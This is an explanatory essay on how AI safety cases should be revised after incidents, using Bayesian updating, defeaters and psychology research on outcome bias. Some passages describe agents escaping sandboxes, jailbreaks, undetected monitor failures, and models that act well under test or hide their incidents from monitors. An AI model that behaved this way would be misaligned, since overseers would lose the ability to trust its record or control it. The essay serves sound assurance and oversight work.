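# How AI safety cases are revised after incidents, and whether good and bad outcomes are weighed alike

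## What a safety case is and how an incident bears on it

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and military equipment, and since about 2024 researchers and AI companies have tried to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the method became more common after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. Reviewers treat a system as unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. There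 is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners believe in the method.

Developers write much of a safety case before the system has seen real use. Once the system is in use, months without trouble, clean test results and incidents are all evidence about the same claims. An incident is an event in which the system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds in the real world. One worry is that AI developers count uneventful months as support for their safety arguments but attribute incidents to bad luck. Testing whether they do this requires a fairly exact account of how an incident affects a safety argument.

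### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means. Their example is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and how long the case stays valid. The evidence is what the developer has observed or collected, including test results, expert judgements and records of how the company works. The argument explains why that evidence shows that the system meets the objective.

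The argument is structured like a tree, with one top claim, sub-claims beneath it and evidence at the ends of the branches. For example, a hypothetical company builds a practice network to test how well an AI agent, a model that can run commands and work through a long task alone, breaks into computers. The top claim is that the testing will harm nobody outside the company. The two sub-claims are that the practice network has no connection to the internet and that no machine inside it does any work for outsiders. They support the top claim on the assumption that an agent can harm only what it can reach. The evidence for the first sub-claim is a scan in which an engineer found no open connection, and the logs of two hundred earlier test runs, which show no outside traffic.

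In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the steps in such a tree to be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. The invented case does not meet this standard, because an engineer could copy the agent's code onto a laptop and carry it out of the building. It also needs the claim that nobody takes the agent's output off the network by hand. A large part of the reason for writing a step out in full is to find missing claims like this one.

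The step from evidence to claim needs the same care. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish measured claims, such as "the scan found no open connection", from useful ones, such as "there is no open connection". Getting from the first to the second requires a theory of what the scan would catch. They judge that AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories, and that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system or its safeguards fail) therefore yield very low confidence.

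### Three lines of argument for frontier AI

Most arguments that a frontier model is safe follow one of three lines, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls inability, control and trustworthiness. An incident can invalidate one of these arguments but not another.

An inability argument is the claim that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A red team lists ways a user or the model itself might cause a catastrophe, then designs simpler stand-in tasks that the user or model would have to be able to do to succeed. Engineers train the model on these tasks, and it still fails. The argument depends on the training having brought out whatever ability the model has, and on the red team being about as inventive as later users. An incident counts against the argument when someone uses the released model to do something the tests indicated it couldn't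 do, perhaps by building software around it that the red team hadn't thought of.

A control argument accepts that the model may be dangerous and relies on safeguards such as filters, monitors and isolated environments. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assume that some users and some models will pursue the best strategy open to them. A failed attempt to get around the safeguards therefore doesn't weaken the argument, but a successful one does. Examples include a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) that yields dangerous help, an agent that leaves its sandbox, and a breach that a monitor fails to flag.

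The third line of argument, trustworthiness, is that the model could do the harm but would not try. The evidence for it is good behaviour across many situations, plus some reason to expect the same behaviour after release. An attempt to cause harm weakens this argument even if a safeguard stops it. A near-miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, may therefore support a control argument while weakening a trustworthiness argument. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also seriously weakens the trustworthiness argument, because a model that behaves well when it knows it is being tested may not do so in real use.

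Clymer and colleagues add a fourth line of argument, deference, in which people accept the word of AI advisers they have good reason to trust. This argument would be weaker if an adviser approved a system that then failed. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as models improve. Changing arguments is legitimate, but the new one needs its own evidence. For example, a developer who says after an escape that the agent got out but meant no harm has switched from control to trustworthiness.

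### Defeaters

A defeater, in safety engineering, is a reason to doubt a step in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the drone may meet unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater means that the evidence no longer gives much reason to believe the claim, though the claim may still be true. Some authors divide undercutting defeaters further. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), for example, uses separate terms for doubts about the evidence itself and doubts about the inference from it.

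Suppose a stranger complains to the invented company that somebody has been guessing passwords on a server, and the traffic turns out to come from the agent. The practice network fetched software updates through a relay, and the relay passed on any request it received. This is a rebutting defeater because it shows that the network had a connection to the internet. Engineers then discover that the logs of the two hundred quiet runs recorded traffic only at the main gateway, so those runs would have looked just as clean if the agent had been reaching the internet. This second discovery is an undercutting defeater because it means the logs are not evidence either way.

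Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook, and they affect more claims. The relay concerns only one network, but the blind spot in the logs affects every claim the company bases on logs of that kind, including claims about networks where nothing has gone wrong.

An incident that undermines one claim also undermines the claims that depend on it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method in which a confirmed doubt leaves a claim either false or unsupported, and a doubt that investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss leaves it unsupported. Unresolved doubts therefore count against the developer. An unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, up to the top claim. The paper identifies seven components that must all hold in one small fragment of a case about cyber misuse. If the seven are independent, 95 per cent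 confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. If an incident then reduces confidence in one component to 80 per cent, confidence in the conclusion drops to about 77 per cent.

### Fixing the system and revising the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to answer a defeater. Closer analysis may show that the doubt was mistaken. If it doesn't, the developer adjusts "the system and/or its assurance case". A system fix changes the model, its safeguards or its surroundings, while an argument revision changes the claims, the evidence or the stated confidence in the safety case. After an incident, a developer can do one, both or neither.

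Shutting the relay fixes the hypothetical company's system. To revise its argument, the company also has to strike the two hundred runs from its evidence, re-examine its other networks, and lower its confidence in the kind of scan that missed the relay. If it only shuts the relay, the claim that "the network has no connection to the internet" goes back into the safety case. That claim is probably true this time, but it rests on the same scan and logs that supported it when it was false.

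The network is safer without the relay, but the company may now be justified in having less confidence in the repaired network than it announced before the incident, because it has learned that its way of checking networks can miss an opening. Barrett and colleagues do not settle whether removing a defeater should only restore the earlier confidence or raise it. Neither answer suits a case in which the incident has also discredited the method of checking.

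A developer is sometimes right to leave a safety case unchanged after an incident. If the developer has claimed that a filter stops 99 attempts in 100, one success in 100 is consistent with the claim and requires no revision. Five successes in the next hundred would be a reason to revise it. This is the best defence for leaving an argument unchanged, but it works only if the developer stated a rate beforehand and has kept count since. Buhl and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking, along with a list of triggers, such as a new jailbreak, that would oblige the developer to update the case. Clymer and colleagues go further and want auditors to revoke a system's certification if new evidence invalidates its safety case. Gohar and colleagues recommend that developers also record why they dismissed a doubt, since a later reviewer can learn as much from a rejected argument as from an accepted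 one.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also describe using a safety case to guide the response to an incident. In an example from *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, somebody posts a jailbreak on social media, and the incident team consults the existing safety case to decide whether the safeguards need improving. This is sensible, but somebody still has to ask how the jailbreak affects the case's argument that the system is safe.

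### Where the arguments appear

Outsiders can see a revision to an argument only if the developer has published the argument, and AI companies spread theirs over several documents. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that says which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published examples. A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and reports its test results. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain inability arguments, though not set out as such.

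Risk reports come closest to a safety case in function. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering capabilities, safeguards and the overall level of risk. The policy also recommends that any frontier developer whose models cross certain thresholds make "a strong argument" that it has contained the danger, though Anthropic stops short of committing to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do. Each report must also look back at the last one, covering changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models inside the company, and missed or altered safety goals. It does not have to separately address claims in the previous report that have since proved wrong, although the review of decisions about internal use must take new information into account. The policy also names two occasions for publishing an analysis between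 reports. Both involve a more capable or riskier model, and neither is an incident as such.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a "supplemental safety case" only when a model reaches a critical capability level, at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk of misuse is acceptable, it also weighs the "historical incidence and severity of related events", so a record of few or minor events explicitly counts in a model's favour. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier promised to review and update both the safeguards and the safety case after release.

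Few of these documents are full safety cases. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on release, whereas those in other industries cover a system from its first design until it is scrapped. They warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case only to approve, without scrutiny, what they had already decided.

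### Asymmetric handling

Asymmetric handling means giving favourable evidence more weight, or unfavourable evidence less, than is justified by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. This standard comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who insist that evidence must both fit a claim and discriminate between the claim and its negation. The likelihood ratio measures this discrimination as how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under this definition, good and bad results can still deserve different weights. One escape can rightly outweigh a thousand runs without incident, and a badly designed test can deserve little weight whatever its result.

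One reason to expect the problem is that people doing this kind of work are prone to complacency and confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby name as its main hazards. Another, which Barrett and colleagues point out, is that a developer writing a safety case is trying to show that the system is safe rather than find out whether it is. They do not think this disqualifies developers. A defence lawyer also argues one side, and the court reaches a fair verdict because a prosecutor argues the other. On that view, a one-sided safety case does little harm as long as somebody with access and standing is arguing against it.

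People outside a company cannot observe its motives, but they can see certain habits in its published documents. No single habit proves that the company weighs good and bad outcomes differently, because its excuses are sometimes true.

- A bad result gets an excuse that a good result would never have needed. The invented company might say that the run with the relay does not count, because somebody had misconfigured the network. The two hundred quiet runs took place on the same misconfigured network, and the company counted those.
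- The developer cites a clean record without asking whether failures would have shown up in it. For traffic through the relay, the chance that the gateway logs would record an escape was nil. Feakins and colleagues make a related point about aircraft, which are safe because of decisions that engineers took throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".
- A claim becomes narrower after the event. "The agent cannot reach the internet" turns into "the agent cannot reach the internet through the main gateway", and the case appears to have survived. Narrowing is a proper argument revision if the developer admits that the old claim was false and works out what its loss does to the claims above. The warning sign is narrowing without the admission.
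- The rating stays put while its support changes. Before the incident the company called the risk very low because the network was isolated. Afterwards it calls the risk very low because the agent was only following its task. Both reasons may be good, and a well-built case can lose one support and stand on another. But if the second reason was available all along, it should have been in the case before the incident, and if it is new, readers need to see the evidence for it.

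## What a fair update would look like

A developer that weighed its evidence fairly would change its confidence by the amount that follows from probability theory. For a system that rarely fails, a quiet month should raise confidence a little and an incident should lower it a lot.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. After an observation,

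new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a developer is 90 per cent confident that its safeguards contain an agent adequately. The chance of an incident in any month is 0.01 if they do and 0.10 if they don't. A month without an incident therefore has a probability of 0.99 if the safeguards are adequate and 0.90 if they aren't, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. This raises the odds that they are adequate from 9 to 9.9, and the developer's confidence from 90 to about 90.8 per cent. An incident has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 divided by 0.10, or 0.1, which would instead lower the odds from 9 to 0.9 and confidence to about 47 per cent.

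A fair assessor's confidence therefore rises by less than one percentage point after the quiet month and falls by about 43 after the incident. It takes 25 quiet months in a row to make up the loss. A quiet month is weak evidence here because even inadequate safeguards would go without an incident in nine months out of ten.

Good outcomes can be stronger evidence than this. Suppose skilled attackers would defeat inadequate safeguards nine times in ten and adequate ones only once in a hundred. A failed attack then has a likelihood ratio of 9.9 and raises confidence that the safeguards are adequate from 0.90 to about 0.989. A developer may therefore be justified in giving a passed test a lot of weight, provided an unsafe system would probably have failed it.

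### Gains and losses balance in advance

Before the month begins, the developer can work out how likely each outcome is. The chance of an incident is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.019, and the chance of a quiet month is 0.981. Weighting the two possible results by these chances gives

0.981 × 0.908 + 0.019 × 0.474 = 0.900,

which is the confidence the developer started with. The expected change is zero, and this is true whatever numbers go in. It follows from the fact that the probability of a claim is the average of its probabilities after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. Statisticians know this as the law of total expectation. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, describes the consequence for cases like this one: a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to balance a large chance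 of weak evidence in the other.

If a month without incidents raises a developer's confidence that a system is safe, an incident must lower it. A developer whose confidence would stay the same after any incident therefore has no reason to become more confident when none occurs.

Errors from breaking this rule build up quickly. If inadequate safeguards produced ten months with an incident and ninety quiet months, an assessor who counted the quiet months but dismissed every incident would end with odds of about 48,000 to 1 that the safeguards were adequate. Counting the incidents as well would give odds of about 200,000 to 1 that they were not.

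A developer can legitimately make incidents less damaging to its safety case by conceding beforehand that even well-contained agents will have some. If the claim allows for an incident once in twenty months rather than once in a hundred, an incident lowers confidence from 0.90 to only about 0.82. But a quiet month then raises it from 0.90 to only 0.905, because quiet months are less likely under the revised claim. The developer can't use the new rate for incidents and the old one for quiet months.

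### When failures can go unseen

A quiet month is one in which nobody recorded an incident, even if one occurred. If the probability of detecting an incident is one half, the chance of a recorded incident falls to 0.005 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for a quiet month is then 0.995 divided by 0.95, or about 1.047, and confidence rises only to about 0.904. A recorded incident still lowers confidence as much as before, because halving both probabilities leaves their ratio at 0.1.

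| Detection probability | Confidence after a quiet month | Confidence after a recorded incident | Quiet months needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.908 | 0.47 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.904 | 0.47 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.47 | 255 |
| 0 | 0.900 | none recorded | not applicable |

The bottom row is the position of the invented company, whose gateway logs could not have recorded the escape.

These figures assume that monitors are equally good at catching incidents whether or not the claim is true. That is doubtful for some claims about AI, because a model that secretly pursued its own goals would presumably also try to hide the results. Suppose monitors catch every incident when the model is honest but only one in ten when it isn't. The probability of a recorded incident is then 0.01 either way, so neither a recorded incident nor a quiet month is evidence for or against the claim that the model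 is honest. If monitors catch fewer than one in ten of the dishonest model's incidents, a quiet month is slightly more probable when the claim is false, so it should lower confidence in the claim.

Noticing a failure is also of limited use if the record omits what kind of failure it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. A log that records only "failure" doesn't separate needless braking from a missed danger. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to read them cautiously. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, that doesn't show the braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without it. The same problem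 arises in counting a blocked action by an AI agent as a success for the safeguard.

### How much a clean record can prove

The worked example compares two fixed incident rates, but a developer usually wants to know how low a rate the evidence supports. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

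If the invented company's logs had been able to show every escape, its two hundred runs would have supported the claim that fewer than 1.5 per cent of runs end in one. If the logs caught only half of all escapes, the runs would have supported a claim of fewer than 3 per cent. To claim fewer than one escape in a million runs, the company would need three million runs without an escape.

The rule explains a well-known figure about self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per hundred million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate.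 The 95 per cent means that if the cars were worse than human drivers, the chance of such a clean record would be at most 5 per cent. It isn't the probability that the claim is true.

Independence is a strong assumption, because two hundred runs of one agent on similar tasks may be closer to a single trial repeated two hundred times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when assessors doubt their tests are independent, a long enough run of successes can eventually reduce their confidence in a bound on the failure rate. If all the tests pass or fail together, one success guarantees the rest, so a run of ten million is no more surprising than a run of ten. If the tests are independent, the chance of an unbroken run shrinks as the run gets longer, even for a very reliable system. A longer run therefore suggests more strongly that the tests were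 never independent. The effect disappears if the assessor thinks the system may have no faults, since a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Estimating a failure rate with Bayes' rule requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. When a system has never failed, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. The problem is worst for catastrophic failures. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that operators of such robots will in effect only ever collect data without catastrophic failures, and that this data should be interpreted conservatively.

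Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to do this. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues published an early version in 2011, and Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo published another in 2013. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable answer to the question at hand.

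Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor starts with confidence θ that the cars meet an engineering goal of at most ε deaths per mile, and wants to know how confident to be in a looser limit p. After n miles without a death, the worst-case odds that the cars are within the limit are

θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

This again uses Bayes' rule in odds form, with each clean mile as an observation. In the worst case, a car either only just meets the goal or only just breaks the limit, so each clean mile gives as little evidence as possible about which is true.

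Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers and the limit at the human rate. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident in the goal needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95 per cent confidence in the limit. One who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million, and the classical figure of 275 million lies in between. Strong prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the assessor must have a source for it, such as simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. On these beliefs alone, no number of clean miles justifies confidence in a limit stricter than the goal.

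### What "bad luck" is worth

Bayes' rule already accounts for the possibility that the developer's claim is true and the incident was bad luck. In the worked example, adequate safeguards still permit an incident one month in a hundred, and the 0.47 that remains after the incident is the probability that this was such a month. If the developer then cites bad luck to return to 0.90, it counts that possibility twice.

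The developer may still be right, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing it would take to show this. In their scenario, a car kills somebody, there is no evidence of a design fault, and the company attributes the death to "bad luck" and asks to continue testing. Suppose the company started with 90 per cent confidence in its goal and wants 95 per cent confidence in a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. With one death on the record, it needs 3.88 billion miles, whereas without the death it would have needed about 186 million by the formula above. The difference is so large because cars that met the goal might have been far safer than the goal required. A death would be almost impossible for such cars, so the cautious assessor has to treat it as strong evidence that the tested cars are not that safe.

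Another common response is to fix the fault and restart the count of failure-free demands from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that this is often more lenient than keeping the failure on the record and assuming the fix changed nothing. Under a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure to have a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46. If it fails once and the assessor keeps that failure on the record, the total rises to 9,229. After a failure on the hundredth demand, this assessor therefore requires 9,129 further successes, while one who restarts the count requires 4,602. With one of the more conservative priors, a single failure raises the total from 46,861 to 52,320. Assuming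 the fix changed nothing undervalues a good fix, but a developer can get credit for the repair by providing evidence that it worked.

Developers that claim failure is impossible lose the most when a failure occurs. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version of the method, the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults and says nothing else about the failure rate. One failure rules out that possibility and leaves the assessor with no stated belief about the failure rate. The worst-case chance of future failure-free operation then drops to zero, and no later operating record can raise it. To recover, the assessor needs to have said beforehand how rare failures would probably be if the software had faults.

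### When an outside cause excuses an incident

An outside cause, such as a misconfigured network or faulty software from a supplier, is a more specific excuse than bad luck, and it can justify giving an incident no weight as evidence. It does so if, given the cause, the incident was equally probable whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and confidence in the claim should not change. For example, when lightning cuts the power to a monitor, the outage is no evidence about whether the monitor can recognise a dangerous request.

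Most incidents involve more than one event, though, and the cause may explain only some of them. The invented company's agent reached the internet through a misconfigured relay and then guessed passwords on a stranger's server. This incident bears on the claim that the agent would not attack outsiders' machines even if it could reach them. The relay let the agent onto the internet whether or not the claim is true, so that part of the incident has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But the relay doesn't explain the password guessing. If an agent that got online would guess passwords one time in fifty when the claim is true and two times in five when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.05. Confidence in the claim then falls from 0.90 to about 0.31, even with full allowance for the misconfiguration. Reviews of real AI incidents have also cited misconfigurations, which can explain why a model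 reached the internet without explaining what it did there.

The company might add that the agent mistook the stranger's server for one of the practice targets. If it did, the password guessing would be much weaker evidence of how the agent treats outsiders. But this is a new claim, and the company needs evidence for it beyond the fact that it would excuse the incident. Logs in which the agent refers to the server as part of the exercise would be one example.

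An outside cause may really have contributed to an incident and still be covered by the safety claim. "The network has no connection to the internet" is a claim about how somebody configured the network, so a misconfiguration refutes it and can't excuse it. If a claim covers the whole system, including the people who set it up, very few causes fall outside it. If a developer publicly claims that its testing harms nobody, that claim covers harm caused by a careless engineer.

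When the excuse is valid, the incident is usually still evidence about another claim. Careful companies misconfigure networks less often than careless ones, so the relay should lower confidence that this company checks its networks properly, even if it isn't evidence about the agent. And if the company says the set-up was unrepresentative, the incident-free runs on it also lose their value as evidence.

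### Repairs and rescues

Philosophers of science have long debated when it is reasonable to save a claim by blaming something else. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is wrong. So a developer that blames the network and keeps its claim about the model is not making a logical error.

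In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good uses of this freedom from bad ones. A change to the auxiliary assumptions is progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. It is degenerating if it only accommodates the failure that prompted it. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, blamed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet that others named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades and did not find it, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the anomaly. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were respectable because astronomers could check them.

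The company can legitimately repair its safety case by explaining that a relay let the agent out, if it draws predictions from that explanation and tests them. With the relay shut, recorders on every connection should show no outside traffic. If engineers reopen the relay in a sealed copy of the network, the traffic should come back. Other networks built from the same template should have the same hole. If the company also says the agent mistook the server for a practice target, an agent that knows the server belongs to a stranger should leave it alone in a replay of the incident. If any of these predictions failed, the company would know it had misunderstood what happened.

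"This was an isolated event in unusual circumstances" is a rescue unless the company says which circumstances and what should happen when they recur, because without those details it would fit any incident. A prediction that would probably come true anyway is not much better. In the worked example, "There will be no second incident this month" has a 90 per cent chance of coming true even if the safeguards are inadequate. In Bayesian terms, Lakatos's demand for new predictions amounts to requiring an observation with a high likelihood ratio.

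Lakatos did not think scientists should abandon a theory at its first failure, and a developer can fairly ask for time to investigate. But an astronomer who keeps a theory while looking for a planet puts nobody in danger, whereas a safety case is a reason to keep a system running. Barrett and colleagues' method, which treats a claim as unsupported while a doubt about it is unresolved, suits safety cases better. While it runs the tests, the developer may believe its explanation, but it shouldn't rely on the claim.

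### Measuring the weight of evidence

Confirmation measures quantify how much a piece of evidence supports a claim, separately from how believable the claim already was. In the worked example, the developer is 90.8 per cent confident after a quiet month, but the month's record adds little support because the developer had nearly all of that confidence before the month began.

I. J. Good's measure, which grew out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 10, a quiet month scores about 0.04 and an incident scores −1. Assessors can keep a running total by adding the scores from independent evidence. In 1952, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure that takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides the result by the sum of the two probabilities. It ranges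 from −1 to 1, and gives about 0.05 for the quiet month and −0.82 for the incident. The two measures always rank evidence in the same order because both depend only on the likelihood ratio.

To use either measure, an assessor must estimate how probable the evidence would be if the system were unsafe. This is the main benefit for a safety case, because a developer looking for supporting evidence can easily skip that question. The measures also help in choosing what to test next. After fifty successes on one kind of test, everybody expects a fifty-first, whether the system is safe or not. A different kind of test, which an unsafe system might well still fail, can provide more evidence.

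A fair update is difficult for frontier AI because nobody has good estimates of the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence in their cyber misuse case, though the attempt improved the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) tried confirmation measures on a published argument that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Because the probabilities were highly subjective and the test results overlapped, the main text used verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of point estimates. The model's poor results on stealth tests moderately supported the claim that it lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter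 in real use. The two reviewers who did this work found the exercise valuable for their own understanding, but said its outputs "were not directly useful".

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give examples of harm from both numbers and words. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby defend numbers as a supplement to an argument that has already passed a logical check. They have also withdrawn one of their own methods from general use. It multiplied the confidence in each sub-claim to get the confidence in the claim above, and it gave very low results at the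 top of almost any large case, regardless of the argument. They still think multiplication is right in certain circumstances.

The worked example is useful even if its probabilities are rough estimates. Suppose the chance of a monthly incident under inadequate safeguards could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.50, rather than exactly 0.10. Confidence after one incident could then be anywhere from 0.82 down to 0.15, so a developer that published the figure 0.47 would be claiming too much precision. But across that whole range, an incident lowers confidence by more than a quiet month would raise it, so a developer can tell without exact probabilities that one quiet month doesn't cancel an incident.

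## Experiments on how people judge good outcomes, bad outcomes and near-misses

People rarely revise their beliefs by working out likelihood ratios, and since the 1970s psychologists have measured how far everyday judgement departs from that standard. Some of the biases they found would make a developer too slow to revise a safety case after an incident, while others would make a reviewer too harsh. Psychologists report many of these results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

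### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result reveals nothing about how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but the operation kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Their ratings averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.7 points. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the gap smaller.

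The students might have assumed that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. To avoid this, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate choices between simple gambles, such as taking an 80 per cent chance of $300 instead of a certain $200. The participants knew that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the gambler had no extra information. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated that choice 7.5 on average when the gamble paid off and −6.5 when it didn't.

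In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their predictions, then repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large effect (d = 1.10). The effect was somewhat smaller when the patient made the decision (d = 0.77). In the original experiment, seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias. Only 44 people in the replication took that view, and they were biased too (d = 0.64). Most of the others thought outcomes should count.

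Outcome bias makes people too harsh after a bad result as well as too generous after a good one. A developer with only this bias would overreact to incidents rather than excuse them. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. Neither bypass experiment can separate the harshness from the generosity, because nobody rated the decision without knowing the result. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues added a rating made without knowing the result, so that they could measure shifts in either direction.

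One result in the replication comes closer to showing that people treat good and bad outcomes differently. Participants held the decision-maker more responsible for a success (6.01 on a seven-point scale) than for a failure (5.51), though the decision was the same. But they were judging strangers, and Aiyer and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising because an earlier study of road accidents had found the opposite.

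It is also sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey's experiments show an error only because the participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Someone who knows less can fairly take a bad result as a sign that the decision-maker ignored a risk, and Baron and Hershey think this is especially true when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Regulators and the public are often in that position with an AI company. Outcome bias concerns only whether the people who approved a system decided well. Even if they did, given what they knew, an incident is still evidence that the system is less safe than they thought.

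### Near-misses

An observer who looks only at results will count a near-miss as a good outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. In the scenario, as the researchers later described it in the *Harvard Business Review*, a project manager short of time launches an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw or holding a peer review. In one version, nothing goes wrong. In another, the flaw causes a problem, but the craft still sends its data because the sun happens to be in the right position. In the third, the sun is in the wrong position and the craft is lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the smooth launch, and lower after the loss.

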